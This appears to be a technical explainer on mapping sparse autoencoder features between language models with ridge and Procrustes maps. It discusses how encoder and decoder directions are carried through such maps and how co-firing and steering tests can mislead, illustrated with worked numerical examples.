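# Do linear maps between language models preserve the identity of sparse autoencoder features?

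## Features, activation spaces and three meanings of "the same feature"

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a single language model, usually from one layer. It splits those activations into thousands of features, many of which represent something a person can name, such as Arabic script, strings of DNA letters, or the abbreviation of one journal's name in a citation. A linear map fitted to two models' activations on the same text can carry a feature from one model (the source) to the other (the target). Whether it is still the same feature after mapping is an empirical question, and part of the difficulty is that "the same feature" can mean at least three things.

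### The residual stream

A transformer language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. The model keeps a list of numbers for each token, which starts as a fixed entry for that token called its embedding. Each layer computes a result from the list and adds it to the list. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, but whatever a layer adds to it stays available to later layers unless one of them removes it.

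An activation vector is the contents of the residual stream after a given layer, at a given token. Its length is the model's width. Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open models, have widths of 512 and 1,024, according to *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). The width of a large model can be in the tens of thousands.

A single number in an activation vector usually means little, so interpretability researchers look at directions, which are fixed patterns of proportions across all the numbers. They measure how strongly a direction is present in an activation vector by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products (the dot product). The working assumption is that models store many of their concepts as directions, and store more concepts than they have dimensions, so the directions must overlap somewhat. This assumption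 has known exceptions. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) build on it in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, but think it unlikely that every feature is a direction.

### How an SAE encodes and decodes

An SAE takes an activation vector $x$ and works in two steps. Written out for one feature $i$ among many, the encoding step is

$$f_i(x) = \sigma(e_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

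and the decoding step, which uses all the features together, is

$$\hat{x} = \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i + b$$

Here $e_i$ is the feature's encoder direction and $d_i$ is its decoder direction, both with the same number of entries as $x$. The $b$ terms are constant offsets. The function $\sigma$ sets weak or negative scores to zero, so that only a few features are active on any one token. A feature "fires" when $f_i(x)$ is above zero. Training adjusts the directions and offsets so that the rebuilt vector $\hat{x}$ is close to $x$ while few features fire at a time. The number of features is much larger than the width of the model. A publicly available SAE for one layer of Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT has 131,072 features.

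In an invented example, a model of width two has one feature for chemistry, with decoder direction (1, 0), and one for medicine, with decoder direction (0.8, 0.6). A token in a text about drug dosing contains three units of chemistry and two of medicine, so its activation vector is 3 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0.8, 0.6) = (4.6, 1.2). If the encoder direction for chemistry is (1, −1.33) and we ignore the offsets, the encoding step gives 4.6 − 1.6 = 3, the right amount of chemistry. The decoding step then adds 3 × (1, 0) to the rebuilt vector, and the medicine feature adds the remaining 2 × (0.8, 0.6).

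Real features are messier. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) examines a feature that fires on Arabic script. The SAE worked on the activations of the 512 neurons in a one-layer transformer rather than on a residual stream, but its equations have the same form. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the feature fired. The second share was 98% where the feature fired strongly and only 25% where it barely fired. In five examples, the feature also did not fire on the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, but a different Arabic feature did.

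They then tested how the feature affects the model's output. When they subtracted $f_i(x)\,d_i$ from the activations, which removes only the feature's contribution, the model predicted Arabic tokens less well. They also gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, held the feature at its highest observed value and let the model continue. They took the resulting text as further support for the Arabic-script label. These tests are meaningful evidence because the SAE was trained only on activations, so its training did not reward features for having a sensible effect on the output.

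### Why one feature has two directions

Some early SAEs used the same direction to detect a feature and to rebuild it, which is simpler than using two. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, for example, uses one set of weights for both the encoder and the decoder.

In the invented example, using chemistry's decoder direction, (1, 0), to detect chemistry gives the drug-dosing token a score of 4.6 instead of 3, because the medicine direction partly points the same way. A purely medical token with the vector (1.6, 1.2) gets a chemistry score of 1.6, which is a false alarm. The encoder direction, (1, −1.33), gives that token a score of zero because it is perpendicular to the medicine direction. But the encoder direction no longer points along chemistry. Its cosine similarity with the decoder direction is 0.6, where 1 means two vectors point the same way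 and 0 means they are perpendicular.

Trained SAEs show the same pattern. Bricken and colleagues found three features for base64, a scheme for writing computer data as letters and digits. Their decoder directions are close together because the features have similar effects, but their encoder directions are further apart, which keeps the features from triggering one another. In a comment published with the paper, Neel Nanda reported a replication on another one-layer model, where the median cosine between each feature's encoder and decoder directions was only 0.5. With more features than dimensions, an encoder direction can't be orthogonal to all the other features' directions, so the learned direction is a compromise, and the cut-off in $\sigma$ removes much of the remaining noise.

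So the encoder direction detects whether the decoder direction is present in an activation. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) even treats an SAE as a large set of probes without labels, where a probe is a direction used only to detect whether a concept is present. The decoder direction is the natural one for steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations while it runs and observing how its output changes.

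Detection and steering can favor different directions even when no SAE is involved. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) computed directions for truthfulness and for sentiment from labelled texts in three models. The directions ranged from the plain difference between the two classes' average activations to the same difference corrected for how widely activations scatter within each class, which in theory makes the better detector. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the plain difference than the best direction for detection was, though the best steering direction varied with the layer and the texts. A researcher who maps a feature to another model therefore has two vectors to map, one for detection and one for steering, and the map may preserve one better than the other.

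### Why raw coordinates do not match across models

The decoder directions of features from two different models often can't be compared directly, because they have different numbers of entries. A direction in Pythia-70M has 512 entries and one in Pythia-410M has 1,024, so their dot product is undefined.

Even if two models have the same width, coordinate 300 of one has no reason to correspond to coordinate 300 of the other. Each layer reads from the residual stream through one weight matrix and writes to it through another. Rotating the whole stream and applying the matching rotation to all of those matrices changes the numbers in the activation vectors but leaves the model's outputs the same. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tested this in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* by randomly rotating a 200-million-parameter model, whose normalisation step they had altered so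 that it did not depend on the coordinates. The rotation changed the model's prediction error by far less than the error varies between training runs.

In practice, some coordinates stand out, with values up to 20 times larger than those of any other. Elhage and colleagues tentatively attribute this to Adam, a standard training algorithm that scales its updates coordinate by coordinate. These outliers break the perfect symmetry of the theory, but they hardly help with matching features, because we cannot tell from a coordinate's unusually large values in one model which coordinate of another model does the same job.

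Activations also differ in scale between models. Sadeghi and Becker report that the average variance per coordinate, within one class of texts, is about 0.01 in LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B-it. A typical deviation is therefore about 0.1 in LLaMA and 60 to 85 in Gemma, so a vector large enough to overwhelm LLaMA's activations when added to them could have almost no effect on Gemma's.

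Some translation between the spaces has to come first, and the simplest candidate is a linear map fitted on shared text. The rotation argument doesn't settle how faithful this map can be, because separately trained models are not exact copies of each other in the way that a model and its rotated version are. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes the strong hypothesis that models of one architecture do compute the same function up to a rotation of the residual stream.

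### Firing, effect and place

A direction mapped into the target model could be "the same feature" as the original in three senses. It could fire on the same text, have the same effect on the output when someone shifts the model's activations along it, or have the same position relative to the other features.

Smoke detectors in two buildings illustrate the three meanings. Burnt toast sets off both detectors, but one sounds a siren and the other silently closes the fire doors, so they match in firing but not in effect. A push-button in the second building sounds the same siren as the first building's detector. These two have the same effect, but they differ in firing because burnt toast doesn't set off the button. Place depends on what else is installed. A detector that is the only sensor in its building has a different place from one between a heat sensor and a carbon monoxide sensor, even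 if both give identical readings for burnt toast.

Bricken and colleagues compared how pairs of features fire and what effect they have, taking each pair from two one-layer models that differed only in their random starting point. They measured agreement in firing by correlating the two features' activations over about 41 million tokens. They measured agreement in effect by correlating the features' logit weights, which approximate how much each feature raises or lowers the score of every token in the vocabulary. The Arabic-script feature and its counterpart had a correlation of 0.91 for firing and 0.23 for effect. A pair that fires on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations, had a correlation of 0.98 for firing but a negative correlation for effect.

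The authors reasonably doubt that the two "pone" features, which detect nearly the same thing, differ in effect as much as their output weights suggest. Both features strongly promote a single token, the full stop that follows "pone" in a citation. All the other weights are small, and the authors attribute them to interference, which comes from packing many features into few dimensions. There are thousands of these small weights, so they obscure the features' agreement on the full stop when all the weights are compared. When the authors counted only a feature's effect on the token that actually came next, weighted by how strongly the feature fired, agreement in effect tracked agreement in firing quite closely. They concluded that correlated firing is a good proxy for both, but limited the claim to one-layer models, where a feature acts almost directly on the output. In a deeper model, many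 later layers can change a feature's effect before it reaches the output.

Evidence from a larger model suggests that features can be similarly good at detecting a concept but differ in how well they steer the model towards it. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) had AI agents search the Gemma-2-9B-IT dictionary for the feature that best represents each of 20 concepts, such as text in Portuguese, and scored each choice against a reference feature picked by experts. The features chosen by Kimi K3, the best agent overall, scored 92.91 out of 100 at telling texts with the concept from texts without it, compared with 98.92 for the experts' features. At steering the model's output towards the concept, they scored 30.26, compared with 57.75 for the experts'. Part of that difference may come from the set-up, since the researchers tuned the steering strength for the agents' features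 but kept it fixed for the experts', and another language model judged the outputs. The result is still a reason not to infer a feature's effect from when it fires.

Fewer studies have examined place directly. Bricken and colleagues observed that decoder directions form clusters, with small angles between related features. They suspect this is mainly because the features in a cluster have similar effects on the output, rather than because they fire together. If so, place and effect are not fully independent. A feature's place could be described by its angles to its neighbours, which a rotation would preserve but a map that stretches some directions more than others would change.

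A feature's neighbours depend on the SAE, however. Bricken and colleagues found one base64 feature in a dictionary of 512 features, three in a dictionary of 4,096, and many more in one of 16,384. The base64 feature in the smallest dictionary fires on roughly the same text as the three in the 4,096-feature dictionary combined, so it has no single counterpart there. Retraining an SAE on an unchanged model can also change which directions it finds. A mismatch in a feature's place among its neighbours may therefore come from differences between the dictionaries rather than between the models.

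### What reuse would save

The motive for mapping features between models is largely to save compute and labor. Bricken and colleagues estimated that an SAE with 100 times as many features as inputs, on a layer of width 10,000, would have about 20 billion parameters. After training, a person or program must examine what each feature fires on and describe it, and this work starts again with every new model. If features kept their identity when mapped between models, a laboratory could label one dictionary well and reuse its descriptions, its monitors (automatic checks that flag when a chosen feature fires) and its steering directions.

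These uses need different kinds of identity. A monitor needs the two features to fire on the same inputs, even if their effects differ. That is also enough for a carried label that only describes what the feature detects. Steering needs the features to have the same effect. An auditor who wants to know which other concepts the target model groups with a concept such as deception also needs the feature to keep its place among the others. Using the carried dictionary as a starting point for training a new SAE demands the least, because further training can correct the map's errors. Chen and colleagues did this between two small Pythia models and reached high reconstruction quality with 30 to 50% less computation than training from scratch.

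## How a map is fitted and how a feature is carried through it

All of these uses begin with a map between the two models' activation spaces. To fit one, a researcher runs the same text through both models, pairs up the activation vectors and uses ordinary regression to find the matrix that best predicts the target's vectors from the source's. This takes little compute compared with training an SAE; Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps on CPUs. Carrying a feature through the map then takes one matrix multiplication for each of the feature's two directions. But the regression minimizes average error, so a matrix can predict activations well overall and still turn a particular feature into something else.

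### Pairing the activations

The text can be any sentences that both models can read, and it needs no labels. Sadeghi and Becker took 6,400 sentences from WikiText-2, a standard dataset drawn from Wikipedia, and used each one both in full and cut off halfway, for a total of 12,800 texts.

Each model has its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so one sentence may produce nine activation vectors in the source and eleven in the target, but regression requires them in pairs. Sadeghi and Becker kept only the last token's vector, the only one that can depend on the whole sentence in a model that processes text from left to right. Another option is to average all the vectors in a sentence (mean pooling). A finer method cuts the text into short windows whose boundaries fall between tokens in both models, and averages within each window. In *Transporting Task Vectors across Different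 Architectures without Training*, Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026) carry weight changes rather than features between models. They stretch the shorter token sequence to the length of the longer one by interpolation, which is simple but can pair one word's vector with a neighbouring word's.

The choice matters because an SAE feature fires on individual tokens. If a feature fires on one token of a 20-token sentence, mean pooling divides its contribution by 20. Two models' activations can also be much more similar for whole sentences than for single words. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) compared small models, each trained on a single language, using sentences and their translations. It scored the similarity of their activations from 0 to 1 with a measure that ignores rotation and overall scale. Over 36 language pairs, the average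 score on one set of translations was 0.72 for mean-pooled sentences and 0.78 when later tokens counted for more, but only 0.38 for individual words matched with their translations. Translation itself must account for some of that drop, since words seldom correspond one to one.

The next step is to centre each model's vectors by subtracting their average over the sample. This average is the same for every sentence, so it cannot help tell sentences apart.

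The researcher also sets some text aside to test the map. The usual score is explained variance,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum \lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert y - \bar{y} \rVert^2}$$

where $y$ is a target activation, $\hat{y}$ is the map's prediction and $\bar{y}$ is the average target activation. A perfect map scores 1. A map that does no better than always predicting the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. Held-out sentences from the same collection show whether the map works on new sentences, but not whether it works on other kinds of text. The maps of Sadeghi and Becker explained 48 to 70% of the variance on held-out Wikipedia text, but only 13 to 47% on the answers and reviews that they used to study truthfulness and sentiment.

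### Ridge and Procrustes

Let $X$ hold the centred source activations, with one row per sentence, and let $Y$ hold the centred target activations in the same order. The source has width $d_A$ and the target has width $d_B$, so the map is a matrix $M$ with $d_B$ rows and $d_A$ columns.

A ridge map minimises the squared prediction error plus a penalty on large weights, $\sum \lVert y - Mx - b \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert M \rVert^2$, where $\lVert M \rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $M$. The solution is

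$$M = Y^\top X\,(X^\top X + \alpha I)^{-1}, \qquad b = \bar{y} - M\bar{x}$$

The first factor, $Y^\top X$, measures how strongly each target coordinate varies with each source coordinate. The second factor corrects for source coordinates that vary together. The penalty $\alpha$ keeps the inverse stable, and the researcher picks the value that predicts best on text left out of the fit. The two models can have different widths because $M$ need not be square.

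A Procrustes map may only rotate or reflect. Its solution uses the singular value decomposition of the same matrix $Y^\top X$:

$$Y^\top X = U S V^\top, \qquad Q = U V^\top$$

The decomposition pairs each source axis (a column of $V$) with a target axis (a column of $U$) so that the two models' activations vary together along them. $S$ gives the strength of this covariation for each pair. Dropping $S$ leaves a map that takes each source axis to its partner and keeps all lengths and angles.

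When the widths differ, $U$ and $V$ keep only as many pairs of axes as the narrower model has dimensions. If the target is wider, $Q$ maps the source space into it without distortion. If the target is narrower, $Q$ discards some source directions and keeps those that line up best with the target. In that case the formula still maximises the overlap between mapped and actual activations, but this is no longer quite the same as minimising the squared error.

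A pure rotation also can't correct for differences in scale between models, so a rotation from LLaMA to Gemma would predict deviations from the average that are hundreds of times too small. Multiplying $Q$ by one fitted number fixes this. The number doesn't matter for carrying a direction, because the researcher can reset the direction's length afterwards.

Maiorca (2026), in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, pads the narrower model's vectors with zeros, rescales every coordinate in both models to unit variance, fits the map, and then undoes the rescaling on the target side. A feature has to go through all of these steps. Together they aren't a rotation, even if the fitted map is one, because they stretch some coordinates more than others.

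### Carrying the decoder and encoder directions

A decoder direction describes a change in an activation. If the source activation moves from $x$ to $x + d$, the mapped activation moves from $Mx + b$ to $M(x + d) + b$. The offset $b$ cancels and the difference is $Md$. So a decoder direction moves by the forward map:

$$d_B = M_{A \to B}\, d_A$$

An encoder direction has a different job, which is to turn an activation into a score. When only the target model is running, there is no source activation to score, but the reverse map, fitted with the two models exchanged, can estimate one. Putting that estimate into the encoder's formula gives

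$$e_A \cdot x_A \approx e_A \cdot (M_{B \to A}\, x_B + b_{B \to A}) = (M_{B \to A}^\top e_A) \cdot x_B + \text{constant}$$

An encoder direction moves by the transpose of the reverse map, $e_B = M_{B \to A}^\top e_A$. The constant shifts every score equally, so it doesn't change how texts rank. But an SAE feature fires only when its score is above zero, so a researcher has to carry the constant too for the feature to fire in the right places.

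Chen and colleagues used both rules before Sadeghi and Becker, and trained their maps together so that each would undo the other. Sadeghi and Becker fit the two maps separately and apply each rule to its own kind of direction between three model families. The rules agree for an exact rotation between spaces of equal width, because the reverse of a rotation is its transpose, and transposing it again gives back the forward map. They also agree for the Procrustes map with unequal widths if $Q^\top$ serves as the reverse map.

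A feature's encoder and decoder directions can be identical in the source but differ in the target if the map stretches some directions more than others. Suppose the target is a copy of the source with the first coordinate doubled and the second halved. A decoder direction (1, 1) becomes (2, 0.5). The reverse map halves the first coordinate and doubles the second, so an encoder direction (1, 1) becomes (0.5, 2). The cosine between the two is now only 0.47, but both are correct because their dot product is still 2, as it was in the source (0.5 × 2 + 2 × 0.5 = 2). Carrying the encoder by the forward map instead would give a dot product of 4.25.

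For ridge maps, the difference is visible in the formulas. With separate penalties $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for the two fits,

$$d_B = Y^\top X\,(X^\top X + \alpha I)^{-1} d_A, \qquad e_B = (Y^\top Y + \beta I)^{-1}\, Y^\top X\, e_A$$

Both formulas contain $Y^\top X$, but the first corrects for correlations among the source's coordinates and the second for correlations among the target's. The second also equals the solution of a ridge regression that predicts the source feature's score from the target's activations, so the carried encoder direction is fitted to detect what the source feature detects. The carried decoder direction is not fitted to have the right effect on the target's output, so the method favors detection over steering.

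### How a good fit can change a feature

Ridge shrinks directions in which the activations vary little. Suppose the target is an exact copy of the source, so the ideal map changes nothing. The activations vary along two axes, with variances of 4 and 0.04. With a penalty of 1 per sentence, ridge multiplies each axis by variance / (variance + penalty), which is 0.8 for the first axis and 0.038 for the second. A feature that is an equal mix of the two axes is mapped almost entirely onto the first, with a cosine of 0.74 to the original, even though the map explains 95% of the variance in the target.

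This matters for SAE features because many are rare. A feature that fires with strength 5 on one sentence in 1,000 has a variance of only about 0.025. Researchers could lower the penalty, but they usually choose it to minimize total prediction error, which is dominated by common, high-variance directions. A rotation doesn't have this bias because it never shrinks anything.

Both kinds of map have a problem when there are fewer sentences than dimensions. *Thinking in Different Spaces* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) fits maps from larger "teacher" models to smaller "student" models, using only 200 questions in one experiment. The largest teacher has a width of 8,192. After centring, 200 vectors span at most 199 dimensions, so the sample doesn't vary in at least 7,993 dimensions. Ridge sends every direction $v$ in those dimensions to zero, because $Xv = 0$. A feature that lies mostly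 in those dimensions shrinks to almost nothing, and resetting its length to one then magnifies the small part that the sample covered.

For a student of width 2,048, the Procrustes formula needs 2,048 pairs of axes, but the data determine at most 199 of them. The strengths in $S$ for the rest are zero, so any pairing fits equally well and the numerical routine returns an arbitrary one. A feature in those dimensions keeps its full length but is carried to a meaningless direction. Discarding the pairs with zero strength sends such features to zero, as ridge does, so a researcher at least has a warning.

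More text fixes the shortage of dimensions but not a third kind of distortion, which comes from concepts that occur together. Suppose that, of ten sentences, two mention both food and mushrooms, two mention only food, one mentions only mushrooms (growing on a log, say), and five mention neither. The source encodes only food, as 1 or 0. The target encodes food along its first axis and mushrooms along a second, perpendicular axis.

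| Sentences | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 2 with food and mushrooms | 1 | (1, 1) |
| 2 with food only | 1 | (1, 0) |
| 1 with mushrooms only | 0 | (0, 1) |
| 5 with neither | 0 | (0, 0) |

The map has to predict both target coordinates from the source's single number. It predicts the food coordinate perfectly. Its best prediction for the mushroom coordinate is the average within each group of sentences. Half of the four food sentences mention mushrooms, and one in six of the others do. The difference, 1/2 − 1/6, is one third, so least squares with an intercept sends the source's food direction to (1, 1/3), which is food plus one third mushroom. The cosine between this and the native food direction, (1, 0), is 0.95.

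The map predicts the target's activations as well as any map could, and it explains 59% of their variance. But someone who used (1, 1/3) to steer the target towards food would also push it towards mushrooms, though the source feature had nothing to do with them. Using a rotation instead wouldn't remove the mushroom component. With a one-dimensional source, $Y^\top X$ is proportional to (1, 1/3), so the Procrustes map gives the same direction, scaled to length one. Even a million sentences wouldn't help if food and mushrooms occurred together in the same proportions. The extra third would vanish if the text were chosen so that mushrooms were equally common in sentences with and without food.

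The encoder direction is carried through the reverse map, which predicts the source's food value from the target's two coordinates. The first coordinate alone is enough for this prediction, so the carried encoder direction is exactly (1, 0). The same ten sentences therefore give a clean detector but a contaminated steering direction. The next section describes co-firing and steering tests on both directions.

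### Why a high cosine can mislead

A researcher might report the average cosine between predicted and actual activations on held-out text instead of explained variance. Without centring, this measure overstates the map's accuracy, because activation vectors in one model often share a large common part. The outlier coordinates described in the previous section contribute to it. Suppose the average activation has length 3, and each sentence's activation differs from it by a perpendicular vector of length 1. A map that ignores its input and always returns the average then has a cosine of 3/√10, or about 0.95, with every actual activation. A map that scored 0.97 would look almost perfect but improve little on always returning the average.

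Centring the activations before computing the cosine prevents a map from scoring well just by returning the average. Researchers can also fit a second map on shuffled pairs, in which each source sentence is matched with the wrong target sentence. This map can still learn the average and general shape of the target's activations, so any score it shares with the real map doesn't reflect a match in meaning. Another check is to map one sentence's activation and see whether the nearest target activation belongs to the same sentence. A map that always returned the average would pass this retrieval test only by chance.

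Individual directions also need a baseline. Sadeghi and Becker measured the cosine between a carried concept direction and the native one, then shuffled the labels used to compute the source direction and measured again. For some pairs of models, the 95th percentile of the shuffled-label cosines was as high as 0.66. This is probably because activations vary mostly along a few directions. Even the difference between two random groups of texts tends to point along those directions, and a map fitted to minimize total error carries them best. A cosine of 0.6 between a carried and a native direction can therefore be strong evidence or no evidence, depending on the pair of models.

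### Rotation against ridge in practice

Zhou and colleagues used retrieval to compare the two kinds of map on about 5,000 translated sentences for each language pair, with a fifth held out. After a rotation, the nearest activation in the other model belonged to the right translation 88.7% of the time. A ridge map reached 81.4%, a small neural network 80.9%, and the unchanged source activation 0.2%. Ridge had the lower squared error, at 0.439 compared with 0.689 for the rotation. Zhou and colleagues hypothesize that retrieval by cosine depends on angles, which a rotation preserves and ridge distorts to lower the error. That fits the shrinkage described above, since the low-variance directions that ridge suppresses can be the ones that distinguish similar sentences. The models had the same architecture and width, which is close to the best case for a rotation.

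The paper also tested whether the rotated activations work inside the other model. In a German prompt asking for the capital of one country, it replaced the activations at the country's name with rotated English activations for a different country. The German model then gave a higher probability to the second country's capital in 85% of 870 cases, compared with 98% when the replacement came from the German model itself and about 50% for random vectors with matching statistics. Across five target languages, the rotation succeeded in 66 to 85% of cases, and the ridge map did worse. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the layer at which the replacement began was chosen separately for each language to show the rotation at its best. A higher probability also doesn't mean that the model would have named the other capital. Even so, the rotation worked at a single word, although it had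 been fitted on pooled sentences. The experiment carried whole activations, which hold many features at once, so it can't show that any single feature survived.

Rotations also do well when paired text is scarce. Maiorca mapped activations between pretrained text and image encoders and fed them to classifiers trained for the other encoder. The rotation beat a linear map fitted by least squares without a penalty on all nine datasets. But he used about as many paired examples as the encoders have dimensions, which is where unpenalised least squares is weakest, because it has just enough freedom to fit all the noise. On one image dataset, the accuracy of least squares fell sharply at around 700 to 800 pairs and recovered with more. An affine map trained by gradient descent did about as well as the rotation. For image autoencoders, networks that compress a picture and rebuild it, the affine map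 matched the target's activations more closely than the rotation did on all four datasets, so not every pair of spaces differs only by a rotation.

Rinaldi and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they carried weight changes from an image model to a wider one. When they fitted the alignment on a single batch of data, the unpenalised solution lowered the wider model's average accuracy by 16.4 percentage points. Adding a ridge penalty reduced the drop to 1.1 points, and their Procrustes method raised accuracy by 5.8 points.

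Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite. They paired each of five teachers with each of four students and fitted maps on two question sets, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and GSM8K (school arithmetic problems). The table shows explained variance on held-out questions, averaged over the 20 pairings.

| Map | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 0.343 | 0.256 |
| Ridge on shuffled pairs | −0.274 | −0.218 |
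| Procrustes | −0.557 | −1.290 |

The rotation did worse than a ridge map fitted on mismatched sentences. The paper concludes that the models' spaces are compatible up to a general affine map but not up to a rotation.

That conclusion is too strong for features, because explained variance falls when a rotation gets the lengths of vectors wrong, even if their directions are right. If the rotated activations were exact copies of the target's but three times as long, the error would be twice the length of each target vector and the score would be 1 − 4 = −3, although every carried direction would be exactly right. Armstrong and colleagues scaled each activation to length one before fitting, but the spread of the vectors around their average can still differ between models. They attribute the gap to the scaling and the constant offset that a rotation lacks, and an offset has no effect on a carried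 direction.

The shuffled baseline isn't a fair one for the rotation either. Ridge can limit its error by shrinking its predictions towards the average when there is no pattern to fit, but a rotation can't shrink its predictions. A rotation fitted on shuffled pairs would score about −1 if both models had the same spread, and by that standard −0.557 is better than chance. The ridge averages are also identical to those from the experiment with 200 training questions. If the rotations were fitted on that same small sample, most of their axes were arbitrary.

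The same experiment showed that a map can depend heavily on the text it was fitted on. Maps fitted on TruthfulQA scored −3.83 on average when applied to GSM8K, and maps fitted on GSM8K scored −1.73 on TruthfulQA. Armstrong and colleagues read this as evidence that the two kinds of reasoning occupy perpendicular parts of the activation space. A simpler explanation could account for at least part of the collapse. Arithmetic questions have a different average activation from trivia questions, and a map that gets the new average wrong makes an error on every question. Centring each set of questions separately would show how much of the collapse remains. Under either explanation, a map fitted on a few hundred texts of one kind is unreliable for features that matter in another.

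They then tried to correct the students' mistakes on questions that the teacher had answered correctly. They blended the mapped teacher activation into the student's own activation and let the student answer again. On TruthfulQA, this corrected between 14% and 50% of the answers, depending on the pairing, with an average of 25%. Each figure is the best of 128 combinations of layers and blending strength, so part of it is probably luck. On the arithmetic problems, the average was almost the same at the best settings, but it fell to zero once the mapped activation made up 80% or more of the blend.

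Across the pairings, how well a map fitted hardly predicted how many mistakes it corrected (the correlation between explained variance and correction rate was −0.07). Armstrong and colleagues take this to mean that getting the direction right matters more than explaining variance. Their method supports this reading, because it rescaled every mapped vector to the length of the student's own activation, which removes errors of length. But the best explained variance for each pairing lay between about 0.62 and 0.68 on TruthfulQA. With so little variation in fit, the correlation could have been near zero even if better maps do correct more mistakes.

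## How co-firing and steering test a carried feature

A map that predicts activations well on average can still distort an individual feature, so a feature of interest needs its own tests. A co-firing test checks whether the carried direction scores high in the target model on text that makes the source feature fire. A steering test adds the carried direction to the target's activations and checks whether the output moves towards the concept. A direction that has shifted towards a neighbouring concept can still score very well on either test.

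### The co-firing test

The test needs text that played no part in fitting the map. The researcher runs each text through the source model and its SAE, and labels it positive if the feature fires and negative if it doesn't. The same text then goes through the target model, where its score is the dot product of the activation and the carried direction. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly drawn positive scores higher than a randomly drawn negative, with ties counting as half:

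$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_+\, n_-} \sum_{i \in \text{pos}} \; \sum_{j \in \text{neg}} \left( \mathbf{1}[s_i > s_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s_i = s_j] \right)$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of text $i$, and $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of positive and negative texts. A perfect detector gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5.

In the ten-sentence example from the previous section, the forward map sent the source's food direction to (1, 1/3), while the native food direction is (1, 0). The sentences get these scores:

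| Sentences | Target activation | Carried direction | Native direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 with food and mushrooms | (1, 1) | 4/3 | 1 |
| 2 with food only | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| 1 with mushrooms only | (0, 1) | 1/3 | 0 |
| 5 with neither | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

On the carried direction, every food sentence scores at least 1 and every other sentence scores at most 1/3, so the AUROC for food is 1.0, the same as for the native direction. A researcher who relied on this result alone would report that the feature had survived perfectly.

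If the researcher keeps the scores but labels the sentences by whether they mention mushrooms, there are three positives and seven negatives, which makes 21 pairs. On the carried direction, the two positives that also mention food outscore all seven negatives, for 14 wins. The third positive outscores the five sentences with neither concept but scores below the two with food only, for 5 more wins. The total is 19 out of 21, an AUROC of 0.905. On the native direction, the two positives with food each outscore five negatives and tie with two, for 6 points each. The third positive ties with five negatives and scores below two, for 2.5 points. The total is 14.5 out of 21, an AUROC of 0.690.

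The native direction gets more than 0.5 because sentences about food mention mushrooms more often than other sentences do. Comparing only the four sentences that mention food removes this effect. Among these, the carried direction perfectly separates those with mushrooms from those without (an AUROC of 1.0), and the native direction gets exactly 0.5. So it is worth scoring a carried direction on related concepts as well as its own, if possible with its own concept held fixed.

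These figures are for the carried decoder direction. The carried encoder direction, (1, 0), would get the same scores as the native direction, so a researcher who tests only the encoder direction won't notice that the steering vector has a mushroom component.

### Firing labels and concept labels

A co-firing test measures whether the carried direction agrees with the source feature, not whether it detects the concept in the feature's written description. Those descriptions are often wrong. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) took 500 descriptions of SAE features for each of four layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B and had another language model write texts with and without each described concept. The described features detected their concepts with an average AUROC of only 0.695. Choosing instead the feature in each dictionary that best separated a set of training texts raised the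 average on new texts to 0.917. The dictionaries usually contained a good detector for the concept, but often it wasn't the feature with that description. If a carried feature detects its described concept poorly, the description may therefore be at fault rather than the map.

Labels based on when the source feature fires avoid this problem, but they also give a carried direction credit for copying the source feature's mistakes. For example, the Arabic-script feature that Bricken and colleagues studied sometimes fails to fire on the prefix "al-". If a carried version scored high where the source feature missed that prefix, it would correctly detect Arabic script, but the co-firing test would count a false alarm.

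### Choices that move the number

The researcher has to decide what counts as firing. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) counts any activation above zero as firing. Its method identifies a text's language by counting how often each language's features fire, so a faint activation counts as much as a strong one.

The threshold can matter a lot. The Arabic-script feature, for example, was right on 81% of all its firings but 98% of the strong ones. Suppose the carried direction were a perfect detector of Arabic script. If every activation above zero counts as firing, 19% of the positives aren't Arabic and tie with the negatives, so the AUROC is about 0.81 + 0.19/2, or 0.9. If only strong activations count and the researcher leaves out the weak ones, the same direction scores 0.99. The stricter threshold gives cleaner labels but tests only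 the easiest examples, so a report should give the AUROC at several thresholds.

A strict threshold also requires a lot of text. For a feature that fires once in 1,000 tokens, collecting 200 positives takes about 200,000 tokens, and many of the positives may come from one long article on the subject, so they can't be treated as 200 independent pieces of evidence. Sadeghi and Becker had a similar problem with TruthfulQA, which has about seven answers per question, so in their main analysis they estimated uncertainty by resampling whole questions. The equivalent for co-firing is to resample whole documents.

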